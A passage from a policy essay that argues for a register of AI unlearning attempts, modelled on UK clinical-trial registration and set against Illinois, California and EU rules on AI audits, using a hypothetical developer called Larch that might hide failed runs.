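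An auditor should also read the plan when Larch seals it. Otherwise Larch could seal one sentence promising to "test the model", and the match would show only that Larch had sealed a plan with almost no detail.

### Registration at ethics approval in Britain

A fingerprint can't reveal an attempt that the developer never registered. To deter unregistered trials in medicine, journal editors made registration a condition of publication, but a company could choose not to publish. Britain ties registration to ethics approval, which every drug trial needs before it starts.

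The sponsor of a drug trial files one application for both the ethics committee and the medicines regulator. Since January 2022, the Health Research Authority (HRA) has passed details from these applications to ISRCTN, a British register. The sponsor still has to supply further details before the entry is complete, according to the HRA's *Registering a clinical trial*, although the process is usually called automatic registration. If the sponsor chooses ClinicalTrials.gov instead, the HRA doesn't pass the details on. Either way, an official body knows about the trial before the first patient joins.

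The HRA therefore has a complete list of approved trials to check against the registers. The HRA's *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026) covers all 1,346 clinical trials that ethics committees approved in 2024. Sponsors had registered or were registering 94 per cent of them. For another 4 per cent, about 54 trials, the sponsor had given neither a registration number nor a reason. The HRA's *Clinical trial registration report 2024* (2026) lists the trials without a number, along with their sponsors. DeVito and Goldacre had no complete list of approved trials for the United States.

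It is hard to say how much of the British rate is due to the automatic step. The step applies only to drug trials, and sponsors had registered 98 per cent of those, compared with 94 per cent of other trials. But drug companies have other reasons to register, and 72 per cent of all the trials were on ClinicalTrials.gov, to which the HRA does not send trial details.

Publicity and reminders may matter as much. The HRA first published a full list of approved trials in 2023. According to the HRA's *New clinical trial registration report published*, the share of trials with no registration number and no reason given for its absence fell from 10 to 4 per cent by the following year's report.

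The system works much less well at the end of a trial, when sponsors don't need approval. For trials that ended in 2023, sponsors told the HRA that they had published results on a public register in 32 per cent of cases and that they had not in 44 per cent. They sent no final report for the other 24 per cent.

Since 28 April 2026, stricter rules have legally required sponsors of drug trials to register each trial before the first participant joins or within 90 days of approval, whichever comes first. Sponsors must also publish a summary of results within 12 months of the trial's end. HRA's *Research transparency requirements for clinical trials* says that failure to do either is an offence unless the sponsor has a deferral or waiver. A sponsor that abandons a trial before any procedures begin doesn't have to register it. A similar exemption for AI would be harmless, because an attempt that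 Larch cancels before the first run can't pass by chance.

Funding can serve the same purpose as ethics approval. MRC's *Review of clinical trials* says that since February 2020 the Medical Research Council, a public funder, has been able to suspend payments for a trial until the researchers register it. Registers don't always require advance registration. ISRCTN prefers it, but also accepts studies that are under way or finished.

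### Steps that an AI developer can't easily skip

Nobody outside Larch has to approve an unlearning attempt. The nearest equivalents to ethics approval are a training cluster's acceptance of the job, an audit, and the model's release.

On a large cluster, software called a scheduler assigns processors to jobs. It could refuse any job that changes a listed base model unless the job has a register number. This would be the earliest check, and it would count runs that crashed or that Larch stopped. But Larch controls the scheduler, whereas a drug company doesn't control the ethics committee. Larch could also pass off gradient ascent as ordinary training, so the rule would have to cover every job that changes the model, and Larch would have to explain what each was for.

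A small series is also easy to hide. If Larch's 40 runs took about 133 processor-hours, they would use less than 0.06 per cent of what a cluster of 10,000 processors provides in a day, so an auditor who compared total computing time with the register would not notice them. Runs on the largest models would use far more. If Larch rented its processors, the cloud company could keep a copy of the job log that Larch couldn't alter.

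Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see a company's training processes and how it allocates computing power. An auditor could then compare the job log with the register. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, so for now an audit might catch a careless omission but could miss a determined effort to hide runs. An annual audit could also come months after the model's release.

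Release is the hardest step to skip, because a company can't sell access to a model without releasing it, and outsiders can see the release. A regulator or a large customer could reject any removal claim from a series that Larch hadn't registered before the first run. Larch would then have to register every series that might succeed, as with the editors' rule.

The rule would work less well for unlearning than for drug trials, which are usually too expensive to rehearse. Larch could secretly try 40 versions, register the settings and seed of the best one as its first attempt, and run it again. The entry's date would be genuine, and the result would probably be similar.

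An outside body that held the final test questions would limit the damage from unregistered attempts. If it also ran the test, it would know how many times Larch had taken it. This arrangement is the closest match to ethics approval, because Larch couldn't proceed without someone else. But the body would count final tests rather than unlearning runs, so readers still wouldn't know how often the method fails.

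A release rule could also require Larch to state how many removal attempts it had made on the model. Larch could still lie about the number, but it could no longer mislead readers by leaving it out.

### Laws and pledges in late 2026

The main laws and pledges that might support a register don't specifically require developers to disclose failed removal attempts. The Illinois Act comes closest. It places the heaviest duties on companies with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue that train a model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

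The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

The framework must describe how the company applies safeguards against catastrophic risks, but it doesn't have to include how often the company tried and failed to make a safeguard work. When a large developer releases a model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from that model, including the results. Larch could do this for the released version without mentioning the versions it rejected.

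Two provisions could still help. If a company promises in its framework to register every removal attempt, it must keep that promise, and the auditor must check that it does. The Illinois General Assembly also banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. If Larch reported only its one success in twenty attempts, that might count as misleading. But the ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the attorney general would first have to find out about the other nineteen.

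From 1 January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they can lawfully develop or operate such a model in Illinois. The statement is mainly about the company, including its offices and owners. The company normally renews it once a year, so it would not show when individual unlearning attempts took place.

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for approving independent organisations that assess the risks of AI systems, and states that developers do not have to hire these organisations or undergo an audit. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary.

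A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of auditors, not of developers or their attempts. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 nobody may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws without registering. Auditors must report material gaps in the evidence or access they were given. If Larch withheld run logs that the auditor needed, the report would have to mention it. But the law requires the auditor to give that report to Larch, not to the public.

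SB 813 could matter more in future because the agency must set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could recommend registration as an audit standard. In a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, a court could then consider whether an audit had followed that standard, although this would not settle the case. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects the California laws to lead to further audit requirements (MLex, 2026).

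According to Carro and colleagues, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models must evaluate their models for large-scale risks using state-of-the-art methods. A company could evaluate the model it releases this way without reporting every failed attempt to remove knowledge from it.

ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, reported that Anthropic had committed in September to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators might see failed attempts as they happen, which an annual auditor can't do. But that depends on the access the companies give them, and the public will learn about failures only if the evaluators are free to publish them.

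### Starting with a voluntary register

Since no law requires a register, the first one would probably have to be voluntary, but it could still be useful. Few researchers used ClinicalTrials.gov at first, but it was ready when the journal editors began to require registration. A voluntary register of unlearning attempts could test the form and show how much work registration takes. California's working groups would have a real example to study, and a company covered by the Illinois Act could commit in its framework to using the register.

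Honest developers could also benefit, because they currently have no good way to show that a published success wasn't the best of twenty attempts. Carro and colleagues complain that companies disclose very little in the reports published with leading models about whether they ran other tests and left them out. They also suggest that an evaluation contract could require their preregistration protocol. A government department buying an AI system could therefore insist on registration without waiting for a new law.

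The argument against relying on a voluntary register is that developers would choose what to put in it. Those with many failures would have the most reason not to register. A company could also register only the attempts it expected to succeed. A reader who found three successful entries from Larch might assume that Larch had made no other attempts. Because a partial register would look complete, it could mislead readers more than having no register at all.

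The British figures suggest that goodwill wouldn't be enough. Registration was already a condition of ethics approval, yet the HRA had neither a registration number nor an explanation for about one in ten of the trials approved in 2022. Unlike those researchers, who had already told an official body about their trials, Larch would not have told anyone about its attempts.

A voluntary register would work better if readers, auditors and customers treated every unregistered removal claim as the best of an unknown number of attempts. They could do this without a law, and developers that expected to succeed would then have a reason to register before their first run.
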